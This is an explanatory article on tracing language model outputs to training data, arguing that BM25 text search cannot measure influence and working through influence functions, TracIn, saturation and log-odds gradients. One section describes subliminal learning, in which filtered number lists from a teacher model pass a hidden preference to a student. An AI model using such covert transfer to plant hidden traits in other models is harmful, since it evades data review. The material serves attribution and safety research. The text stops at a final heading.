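# Tracing language model answers to training examples: why text search with BM25 does not explain a model's behaviour

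## Two ways to link an answer to training text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it by running it over a very large collection of documents and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts those documents well. Most of what the model states about the world comes from that collection, so people who study or repair these models often want to trace an answer to particular training documents. One way is to search the collection for text that resembles the answer, commonly with BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The other is to estimate which documents changed the model in a way that led it to give this answer, which researchers call training data attribution. A BM25 search takes little computation and its results are easy to read, but it uses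 no information about the model. It can show where a fact appears in the data, but not whether the model's answer came from there, and this limit is clearest when the answer is wrong.

### A wrong answer with the right text in the data

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) controlled every relevant training sentence. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on short statements about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". (Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of texts.) Each fact appeared in thirty wordings, always with the name before the description. When the researchers then gave the description and asked for the name, the largest GPT-3 model scored 0.0%. Two statistical tests detected no difference between the probability the model gave the correct name and the probability it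 gave a random name from the same set.

Anyone who searched the fine-tuning set for "A Journey Through Time" would immediately find the sentence naming Daphne Barrington. That rules out missing data as the cause of the error, but it doesn't explain why the model gave the answer it did, or why the right name was no more probable than any other. Berglund and colleagues traced the failure to word order. For a second group of invented people, they put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and the same model named the right person 96.7% of the time. A BM25 search can't detect this difference because it treats a document as an unordered bag of words, so a sentence and its exact reversal get the same score.

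The example is artificial and GPT-3 is old, but newer models fail in a similar way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model first received the source passage, cut off just before the fact's key name or date, and had to supply the missing piece, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at its end. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do so for 95–98% of the facts. When asked about the facts without the passage, and without reasoning first, the same two models failed on 25–33% of them. A model may, for instance, correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig, yet fail to name the band when asked who first played there. The test is strict, since a fact counts as known only if the model answers four differently phrased questions about it, two in each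 direction. The training data of these models is secret, so Calderon and colleagues could not look the passages up and instead inferred from the completion test that the models had absorbed the facts.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied the same failure by giving 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step). On answers longer than one token, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of the corrected answers may be good guesses, since the hint carries information, but the models could also correct most of those errors by reasoning without the hint.

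A model can also give a wrong answer that no training document states. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that a model trained on error-free text would still make errors. A text search may therefore find documents that state the right answer and none that state the wrong one, and neither result would explain the error.

### What training changes

Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, usually billions of them. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in a form that suits tracing. A document of *t* tokens supplies *t* − 1 exercises, because the model has to predict every token after the first from the tokens before it. In each exercise, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability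 of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. For each batch of text, the software computes the gradient, which measures how the loss on that text would change with a small change to each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. All documents act on the same weights, so a step taken for one document can also shift the model's predictions about very different subjects. The finished weights contain no record of which documents changed them, so tracing an answer to its causes takes more than a lookup.

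Tracing starts from a query, which is a prompt together with an answer. One prompt can give rise to several queries. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) asked a model with eight billion weights to complete "Présent is in the following language:". It answered "English", but the reference answer was "French". One can trace "English" and ask what pushed the model towards it, or trace "French" and ask which training text favoured the answer that did not appear. A prediction is high-loss when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, as with the name Daphne Barrington in answer to the question about the film.

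A proponent of an answer is a training example that a method ranks as having pushed the model towards that answer. Chang and colleagues' gradient-based method searched 365 million web passages for proponents of the answer "English". The third-ranked proponent was a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and some other languages. The notice makes no claim about the word "Présent", so it is not evidence that the answer is true. It is still a plausible cause, because a model trained on text where "English" very often follows mentions of language may default to that answer.

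### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names the two relations that a document can have to an answer. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the answer. The source may contain the same words, paraphrase the answer, or logically imply it, and it need not be in the model's training data. The attribution doesn't depend on the model either, since the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model produced it.

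A contributive attribution points to a training source that mattered to this model's output. To test whether a source mattered, one compares the model with a second model trained on the same data minus that source. Worledge and colleagues distinguish between comparing the loss on the answer, which existing methods estimate, and comparing the meaning of the answer. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, and the comparison is of meaning. If the second model answered "3,475,000 meters", the missing source would not count as a contributor, since the claim is the same. If it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source would count.

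To check a claim, a user needs text that corroborates it, whether or not the model learned the claim from that text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between the output of OLMo, an open model, and its training data. When OLMo's output includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a matching document and, for most web pages, find the original URL.

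Debugging a model is different because the engineer needs to know what caused the model's behaviour in order to change it. Worledge and colleagues state that supporting sources do little to explain why a model generated an output, but they still list debugging among the tasks that need both kinds of attribution. Methods for finding causes sometimes flag training text with no evident connection to the question, and removing such text may not change the meaning of the answer. Worledge and colleagues call for only contributive attribution in other tasks, such as paying authors whose work contributed to an output.

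The terms for these links can confuse readers because papers use them differently. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding text that implies a fact and "influence" for an effect on the model, but they place their work in the field of training data attribution, whose stated aim is to find influential examples. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the terms of Worledge and colleagues and notes that others call the corroborative kind "citation". In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), "contributive attribution" instead concerns whether an answer came from the text in the prompt or from the model's memory.

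Supporting text is training text that states or implies the fact in question, whether or not the model learned from it. Influence is how much a model's output would change if a training example were added, removed or reweighted. Despite its name, training data attribution means estimating influence, not finding supporting text. BM25 search is a form of lexical retrieval, which finds documents only by the words they share with the query.

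### Scoring a ranked list

Both kinds of method return a ranked list of training documents, and researchers mostly grade such lists with two scores borrowed from search engines. Suppose that a method has ranked a thousand documents for each of three queries, and that someone has marked the correct ones:

| Query | Ranks of the correct documents | One over the first correct rank | Share of correct documents in the top ten |
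|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| C | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of the third column, which is 0.43 here. It depends only on the rank of the first correct document for each query, and moving that document from first place to second halves the query's score.

Recall@*k* is calculated from the top *k* results, but its definition varies between papers. One version averages the share of each query's correct documents found in the top ten, which gives 0.50 in this example. Chang and colleagues instead count the queries with at least one correct document in the top ten, which gives two out of three, or 0.67. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, set *k* to each query's number of correct documents. Query A then scores 0.5 because one of its top two results is correct,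 the other two queries score 0, and the average is 0.17. All three averages come from the same rankings, so recall figures from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

What MRR and recall measure depends more on which training examples count as correct than on how the scores are calculated. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) wanted to identify the training examples that taught a model a fact, and they counted the sentences that express the fact as correct. They knew that these sentences could differ from the ones that taught the model, for instance where it had already learned the fact elsewhere, so they built a second test with invented facts to prevent this. On ordinary training data, MRR and recall with such an answer key measure how well a method finds supporting text. BM25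 often scores higher than gradient-based methods, though Yu and colleagues point out that the results conflict across benchmarks.

### What would the model have said without this example?

Influence has no ready-made answer key, because its definition refers to a model that usually does not exist. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change without this training point? In symbols, let θ be the weights after training on everything, and θ₋ᵢ the weights after training on everything except example *i*. The influence of example *i* on a query *q* is then

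influence(*i*, *q*) = loss(*q*; θ₋ᵢ) − loss(*q*; θ).

If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 but would have given it 0.5 without the example, removing the example raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.69, so its influence is 0.18. An example with positive influence is a true proponent, while one with negative influence is an opponent, meaning the answer would have been more probable without it. For a wrong answer, opponents can be as interesting as proponents because they include text that pulled the model towards a better answer.

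Other papers define influence differently. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the change in the model's response and ignores its sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) defines influence by what would happen if a sequence were added to the training set.

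Influence in this sense is specific to one example in one training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that it can depend on the model's design, the training procedure, the rest of the data and even the random seed. The rest of the data matters a great deal when a fact is repeated. If thirty sentences state it, removing one may change almost nothing, even though removing all thirty changes the answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore treat a group's influence separately from that of its members, and report that a group's effect can far exceed the sum of the individual effects.

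Applying the definition literally would require a new training run for every example, which takes too much compute for a large model. An influence function estimates an example's influence without retraining, using gradients and the curvature of the training loss. Chang and colleagues also use the tail-patch score, a direct test that needs little compute. They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved example and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. *LoRIF* (2026) uses the same test because any text search can return training examples that resemble the query but to which the model's behaviour is not sensitive.

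Grosse and colleagues found such a gap when they estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. Training text that contained a query's key phrases in the opposite order had an influence close to zero. They did not study Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models, and neither group retrained GPT-3 without the Barrington sentences. But the two results are consistent, so the sentence that a search for the film's title would rank first probably did almost nothing to make the model more likely to answer "Daphne Barrington" when asked about the film.

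## What BM25 and influence scores are computed from

A BM25 search ranks the sentence about Daphne Barrington first because of a calculation on words alone. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, sets out the version from the search library Lucene, which Anders and colleagues also use to trace model outputs. The score of a document *D* for a query *Q* is a sum over the words *w* in the query:

score(*Q*, *D*) = Σ rarity(*w*) × count(*w*, *D*) / (count(*w*, *D*) + *K*(*D*))

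The count is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The rarity weight depends on *N*, the number of documents in the collection, and *n*(*w*), the number that contain the word:

rarity(*w*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n*(*w*) + 0.5) / (*n*(*w*) + 0.5))

In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The remaining term, *K*, corrects for length:

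*K*(*D*) = *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × length of *D* / average length)

The user chooses the constants *k*₁ and *b*, commonly 1.2 and 0.75. Long documents have a larger *K*, so each occurrence of a word adds less to their score. The first occurrence adds the most. The fraction never reaches 1, so repeating a word can't raise a document's score without limit.

Suppose that a model completes the prompt "Australia capital:" with "Sydney", and that someone searches three documents for the words "Australia", "capital" and "Sydney". Documents A, B and C have six, seven and five words, an average of six, so *K* is 1.20, 1.35 and 1.05 respectively. "Australia" occurs in all three documents, so its rarity weight is only 0.134. "Capital" and "Sydney" each occur in two and have a weight of 0.470. "Sydney" occurs twice in document C, so it contributes 0.470 × 2 / (2 + 1.05) = 0.308 to that document's score.

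| Document | "Australia" | "capital" | "Sydney" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.061 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.274 |
| B: Sydney is not the capital of Australia | 0.057 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.457 |
| C: Sydney ferries serve Sydney, Australia | 0.065 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.373 |

Each score is the sum of the unrounded parts. The top result contradicts the model's answer, the second is about ferries, and the document that names the right capital comes last. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the query raises document A's score to 0.720 and lowers document B's to 0.257.

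### How the influence function is derived

An influence function starts from the model's weights. Let θ be the weights that minimise the average loss over *n* training examples. To see what example *i* contributed, Koh and Liang give it a small extra weight ε in training, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

average loss(θ) + ε × loss(*i*; θ).

Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it.

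The next step is to find how the best weights shift. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. The extra weight adds ε*gᵢ* to this gradient, where *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss on example *i*. The weights must therefore move by some amount Δ that brings the total back to zero. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian matrix *H* describes: it records how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change. A shift of Δ changes that gradient by about *H*Δ, so

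*H*Δ + ε*gᵢ* ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹*gᵢ*.

It remains to find how the shift affects the query. If *g_q* is the gradient of the loss on the query, that loss changes by about *g_q* · Δ. (The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.) With ε = −1/*n*, this gives

influence(*i*, *q*) ≈ (1/*n*) *g_q* · *H*⁻¹*gᵢ*.

This approximates the effect of removing the example, so an example with a positive value is a proponent. Papers often give the effect of increasing the example's weight instead, which reverses the sign. In Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a positive score means the example harms the prediction.

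For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, far too many to store. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single lowest point, but developers don't train large models that way. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a common substitute for *H*, the Gauss-Newton matrix with a small constant added along its diagonal. This matrix always has an inverse, even if training stopped early, but for large models software still has to approximate the inverse.

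### TracIn and the role of curvature

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), credits each example with the changes in the query's loss that occurred when the actual training run used it, so it needs no curvature matrix. A plain gradient step on example *i* changes the weights by −η*gᵢ*, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The query's loss then falls by about η *g_q* · *gᵢ*, or rises if the product is negative.

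Ideally, one would add up these changes over every step that used the example. Few developers save the weights at every step, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals:

TracIn(*i*, *q*) = Σ η*_c* × *g_q*(θ*_c*) · *gᵢ*(θ*_c*), summed over checkpoints *c*.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with more complex update rules. Akyürek and colleagues improved TracIn's results by accounting for one such rule. They also scaled all gradients to the same length, since a few examples with very large gradients can otherwise dominate the ranking.

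A model with two weights shows what the curvature matrix adds. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). The plain dot products are 3 and 1, so at a single checkpoint TracIn would rank the example with gradient (3, 0) first. Suppose also that the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ divides each product by the curvature in its direction, which gives 0.3 and 1 and reverses the order. High curvature means that moving the first weight would greatly increase the overall training loss. If the example with gradient (3, 0) were missing, the other examples would keep that weight close to its present value. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

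In a small model that tells handwritten ones from sevens, leaving out the curvature matrix made every training image of a seven appear to help the model recognise a particular test image of a seven. In fact, many of them made the correct answer less likely, including one that the model treated as very different from the test image. A plain comparison of the pixels also missed these harmful examples.

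### The same ranking for every model

The weights θ appear in every influence formula above, but not in the BM25 formula, which uses only the query text, the documents and two constants. For a fixed query text, BM25 therefore gives the same ranking for every model, including one that still has its random initial weights and one that never trained on the collection. Lù's software calculates the score of every word in every document while it indexes the collection, before anyone types a query. A search then only looks up the stored scores and adds them.

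A model can affect the ranking only if someone adds its output to the query. Anders and colleagues do this by joining each model's response to the prompt before they search. In the worked example, adding the answer "Canberra" would bring document A to the top, and adding "Sydney" would bring up document B. The list depends on the answer's text, not on which model gave it, and a person who typed "Sydney" into the search would get the same list. BM25 therefore can't explain why two models trained on the same text behave differently.

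The argument applies to any method that doesn't use the model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of LAVA, which values training data without reference to a particular model. Influence scores can differ between two models because the models' gradients differ, although this doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate.

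The BM25 formula leaves out the model's starting weights and the order of its training data, both of which shape its behaviour. Training starts from random weights, and two runs that start from different weights end in different models. The order matters because an example's effect depends on the weights when training reaches it. Influence estimates capture these factors only in part. As Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, the ideal version of TracIn almost certainly gives different scores to two identical training examples, but the checkpoint version gives them the same score. An influence function normally uses only the final weights, so the starting weights and the order of the data affect its scores only by affecting those final weights.

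BM25 gives a document the same score whether the model trained on it once or ten times. In the version of TracIn that Akyürek and colleagues describe, each further pass over an example is another gradient step, which adds a term to the example's influence score. If the collection contains ten copies of a document, BM25 gives all ten the same score, and the extra copies reduce the rarity weight of the document's words. BM25 also ignores what the model has already learned, although training on a sentence that repeats a well-learned fact may hardly change the model.

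BM25 also cannot identify text that made an answer less likely. In the version above, every rarity weight is positive and no count is negative, so a document's score is never below zero. Document B denies that Sydney is the capital, but its score still rises with each word it shares with the query. Training on that sentence might make a model less likely to answer "Sydney", or it might make that answer more likely because the sentence puts "Sydney" close to "capital of Australia". A gradient product can be positive or negative, so it can at least represent either effect.

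### Subliminal learning

If this argument is right, BM25 will fail completely when training text changes a model's answers without sharing any words with them. Cloud and colleagues reported such a case, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

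Suppose someone tries to trace this answer with the query "What is your favorite animal? Cat". BM25 gives every number list a score of zero because the lists contain none of these words. It would also give zero to lists from a teacher with no special liking for cats, even though those lists do not pass on the preference. By contrast, the gradients on a list of numbers and on the answer "cat" are taken with respect to the same weights, so their product can be positive even though the two texts share no words.

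*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two student models trained on the same text. A Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote one million number sequences, and the researchers used them to fine-tune a copy of the same Qwen model and a Llama model from a different developer. With the same settings, the Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. There was only one run per setting, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap. A BM25 search of the million sequences would return identical results for both students.

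Cloud and colleagues' explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), is that training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same initial weights closer to the teacher in other respects too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared initial weights are required. On this view, the link between a liking for cats and particular numbers is an accident of one network's internal structure, so a network with different initial weights would not have it.

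Tang and colleagues tested this requirement and found that it does not hold. They used families of small open models whose members differ in known ways, such as their starting weights, their training data or the order of that data. For each teacher-student pair, they ran many versions of the experiment and counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

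| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
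| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

In all eight conditions, students beat the controls more often than chance would explain, so some transfer occurs without shared starting weights. Transfer is much stronger when teacher and student are the same model. The separate effect of the starting weights is less clear, because sharing them made a marked difference among the Pythia models but no visible difference among the OLMo models. The medians exclude every run in which the student failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect in the weaker conditions.

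Other experiments found no transfer between different model families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, and Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers. The teachers' favourite animals were cats, dogs and tigers. The clearest rise was in an OLMo student, which named dogs in 11.9% of its answers before training and 13.2% after, and the researchers concluded that preferences do not transfer between the models. Results therefore differ on whether number sequences can pass a preference to an unrelated model, but the effects that studies did find were usually small.

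BM25 scores also don't take into account the training procedure, which can change a model's answers. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured wolves named the wolf in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that had been present during fine-tuning, the rate stayed below 14% at every rank. They concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they found transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights.

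Part of the signal in the number lists comes from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues took ordinary lists and replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how often the biased teacher (one that loved cats, for example) started its lists with that number. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. The new lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. BM25 also counts words, but a word affects the score only if it appears in the query, and someone looking for the origin of "cat" would not know which numbers to search for.

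### Can a score that ignores the model still track influence?

Subliminal learning is an artificial case, and it doesn't show that BM25 predicts influence poorly in ordinary text. Documents that teach a model a fact usually contain its names and dates, so they share rare words with a question about that fact. BM25 scores could therefore correlate well with influence across many queries, even though they ignore the model.

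Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that some of an example's influence is common to many models. They calculated gradient-based scores from models that had not trained on the data in question, and the scores were still informative across a range of tasks. The useful part of those scores must therefore have come from the examples themselves and the design of the network. However, when they used substitute models with a different architecture, the substitutes' scores did not match those of the target model, even if the substitutes had learned to imitate its outputs. They also note that their main measure of success cannot evaluate attribution for one particular trained model, which is what someone debugging that model would need.

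Experiments are therefore needed to measure how closely BM25 follows influence, and the results may vary with the model and the type of query. Even a high correlation would not help explain why two models differ, because BM25 gives both the same ranking and can match only the part of influence they have in common.

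## How influence depends on the model's loss

BM25 gives a document the same score before and after a model learns the document's content. An influence score changes, largely because the gradient of the loss on a token contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient therefore tends to be large for text to which the model gives low probability, and is almost zero for text it predicts with confidence.

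A language model first calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits *z* into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum. If *y* is the actual next token, the loss is

loss = −ln *p_y* = −*z_y* + ln Σ exp(*z_j*).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is *p_y* − 1 for the actual token and *p_j* for every other token *j*. The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − *p_y*, so every entry shrinks towards zero as *p_y* approaches 1.

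Suppose a model naming the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05, "Sydney" 0.80 and "Melbourne" 0.15. If "Canberra" is the target, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three logits is (−0.95, 0.80, 0.15). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "Canberra" and lowers the other two, "Sydney" most. Once the probabilities are 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, the gradient is (−0.01, 0.008, 0.002), about a hundredth of its former size.

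The gradient for the weights is the gradient for the logits multiplied by a matrix of each weight's effect on each logit. This matrix also varies from token to token, so *p* doesn't fully determine the size of the weight gradient. But in models with seven and eight billion weights, *ConfPO* (2025) attributes more of the variation in gradient size to the token's probability than to the matrix.

### A model with two possible answers

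Koh and Liang show the effect in logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two labels. Each example has a list of features *x* and a label *y*, which is +1 or −1. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − *p*)*yx*. For a query and a training example with the same label, the gradient product is therefore

*g_q* · *gᵢ* = (1 − *p_q*) × (1 − *pᵢ*) × similarity(*q*, *i*),

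where the similarity is the dot product of their features. If the labels differ, the product changes sign. With a similarity of 1, it takes these values:

| Probability of the query's answer | Probability of the training example's label | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0095 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |

The top value is 950 times the bottom one, although the features are the same in every row. If the query and the example were texts, BM25 would give the same score in all four cases.

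For any one query, 1 − *p_q* scales every training example's score equally, so of the two factors, only 1 − *pᵢ* affects the order of the scores. When Koh and Liang left 1 − *pᵢ* out of the influence calculation for their model of handwritten ones and sevens, they overestimated the influence of many training images whose true influence was close to zero.

The curvature matrix also depends on the model's confidence. In logistic regression, each example contributes to it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A confident model has low curvature, and dividing by it makes the scores larger. With a single feature, this multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. However, the raw products in the table don't measure how much an example's influence would differ between two models.

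Chang and colleagues report a comparable effect in their model with eight billion weights. They searched for the correct answers to 5,415 factual prompts and separated the facts that the model got right from those it got wrong. BM25 found supporting sentences about equally well for both groups, with MRRs of 0.591 and 0.593. But one training step on a retrieved sentence had about twice the effect on facts that the model got wrong. A sentence from BM25's top ten raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.66 percentage points for those facts, and by 0.30 points for facts that the model got right. For sentences chosen by their gradient-based method, the figures were 1.42 and 0.69.

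### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already trained on Wikipedia and ran into a problem they call saturation. If the model already knew a fact, its loss on that fact was near zero throughout fine-tuning, and so was the gradient. Scores from the fine-tuning checkpoints then gave almost no information about where the fact came from. A low score is correct here, because the fine-tuning sentences did not teach the model the fact. The researchers focused their tests on facts that the model learned during fine-tuning.

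Saturation is a bigger problem when the model learned a fact from a sentence early in training. By the end of training, the model predicts that sentence with confidence, so the sentence's score, calculated from the final weights, is low. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with common facts. Their model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, but the top-ranked proponent was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model had probably learned early on that Munich is in Germany, which would leave little gradient on sentences containing that fact.

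TracIn can reduce this problem because it includes checkpoints from when the loss was still high. Akyürek and colleagues chose three checkpoints at evenly spaced levels of loss to cover the periods of fastest learning, but the best single checkpoint gave about the same MRR as all three.

### Outliers, long documents and unit normalisation

The same factor gives large gradients to examples that the model never learned to predict, such as those with a wrong label. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found that a small set of these examples can top the rankings for many unrelated queries. They trained an image classifier and retrieved the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places in total but contained only 4,869 different images. The model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of just 0.511.

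A gradient product depends on both the directions and the lengths of the two gradients. An example with a very long gradient can score highly even if its direction has little to do with the query. The usual remedy is unit normalisation, which scales each gradient to length one:

normalised score = *g_q* · *gᵢ* / (|*g_q*| × |*gᵢ*|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Barshan and colleagues use a version that accounts for curvature, which they derive by asking which example would change the query's loss most for a fixed overall change to the model. With their method, the lists contained 26,430 different images on average, and the mean probability of the correct label rose to 0.928.

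Long documents cause a similar problem in language models. Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, so a long passage can have a large gradient without containing anything relevant. When they searched the model's training data without normalisation, long irrelevant texts often came top. Normalisation raised the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252 and the average tail-patch score from 0.04 to 1.95 percentage points. The tail-patch improvement is surprising because that test doesn't penalise an example for changing the rest of the model. Chang and colleagues conclude that the large gradients mostly added noise. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) gives a similar reason for using cosines to select fine-tuning data, namely to stop long answers from dominating.

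Normalisation can also hide high-loss examples. Barshan and colleagues point out that these make poor explanations for an ordinary user but may be useful to an engineer debugging the model, since they include labelling errors.

In the two-label model, normalising the gradient removes the effect of the loss entirely. The gradient is −(1 − *p*)*yx*, and scaling it to length one cancels the factor 1 − *p*. All four rows of the table would then have the same score. Without a curvature matrix, that score, like a BM25 score, would not depend on the model's weights.

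In a language model, the normalised score still depends on the model's weights, because they affect the direction of the gradient. The loss also still has some effect for any text longer than one token. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, each with its own factor 1 − *p*, and normalisation divides the whole sum by one number, so the tokens' contributions keep their relative sizes.

Suppose a training sentence has two important tokens, "Canberra", which the model now predicts with probability 0.99, and an unusual surname, which it predicts with probability 0.2. Suppose also that their gradients, before being scaled by 1 − *p*, are orthogonal unit vectors, and that the query's gradient points in the same direction as that of "Canberra". The sentence's gradient is then 0.01 times the "Canberra" vector plus 0.8 times the surname vector, so its cosine with the query's gradient is only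 0.012. If the model gave both tokens a probability of 0.2, the cosine would be 0.71. The token that states the fact therefore contributes very little to the sentence's gradient, even after the gradient is normalised.

### Negative log-odds

One way to restore the signal from "Canberra" is to calculate the gradient of a different quantity. The odds of a token are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The negative log-odds loss is

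loss_odds = −ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*).

Its derivative with respect to *p* is −1/*p* − 1/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to −1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The derivative of the ordinary loss, −ln *p*, is −1/*p*. Both losses depend on the weights only through *p*, so for a single token

gradient of ordinary loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of negative log-odds loss.

The gradient of the negative log-odds points in the same direction as the gradient of the loss, but it lacks the factor that shrinks to zero as the model becomes confident. When "Canberra" has a probability of 0.99, the negative log-odds gradient with respect to the logits is (−1, 0.8, 0.2) instead of (−0.01, 0.008, 0.002). Yu and colleagues prove that the length of this gradient is between 1 and √2 at any level of confidence. The gradient with respect to the weights has no such guarantee and could still be small for other reasons.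 In the two-token example, both tokens now have equal weight and the cosine rises from 0.012 to 0.71.

TRAK, a gradient-based method from 2023, already used log-odds, but only as an intermediate step. It then converted back to an estimate for the ordinary loss by multiplying each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. Chang and colleagues found that this average is a poor substitute for correcting each token separately. In one of their tests, using the average lowered the MRR from 0.122 to 0.001. Yu and colleagues dropped the correction and used the log-odds gradients directly, which improved results both on invented facts and in a retraining test.

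Dropping the factor changes what the score estimates. The ordinary gradient correctly reflects that, at the final weights, another training step on a confident token would have little effect. The log-odds gradient is more useful for finding text that taught the model something long ago. However, it also gives full weight to tokens that the model could predict before it saw the document, such as "of" after "the capital", because it can't distinguish them from tokens that the model learned from the document.

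### Two questions about a wrong answer

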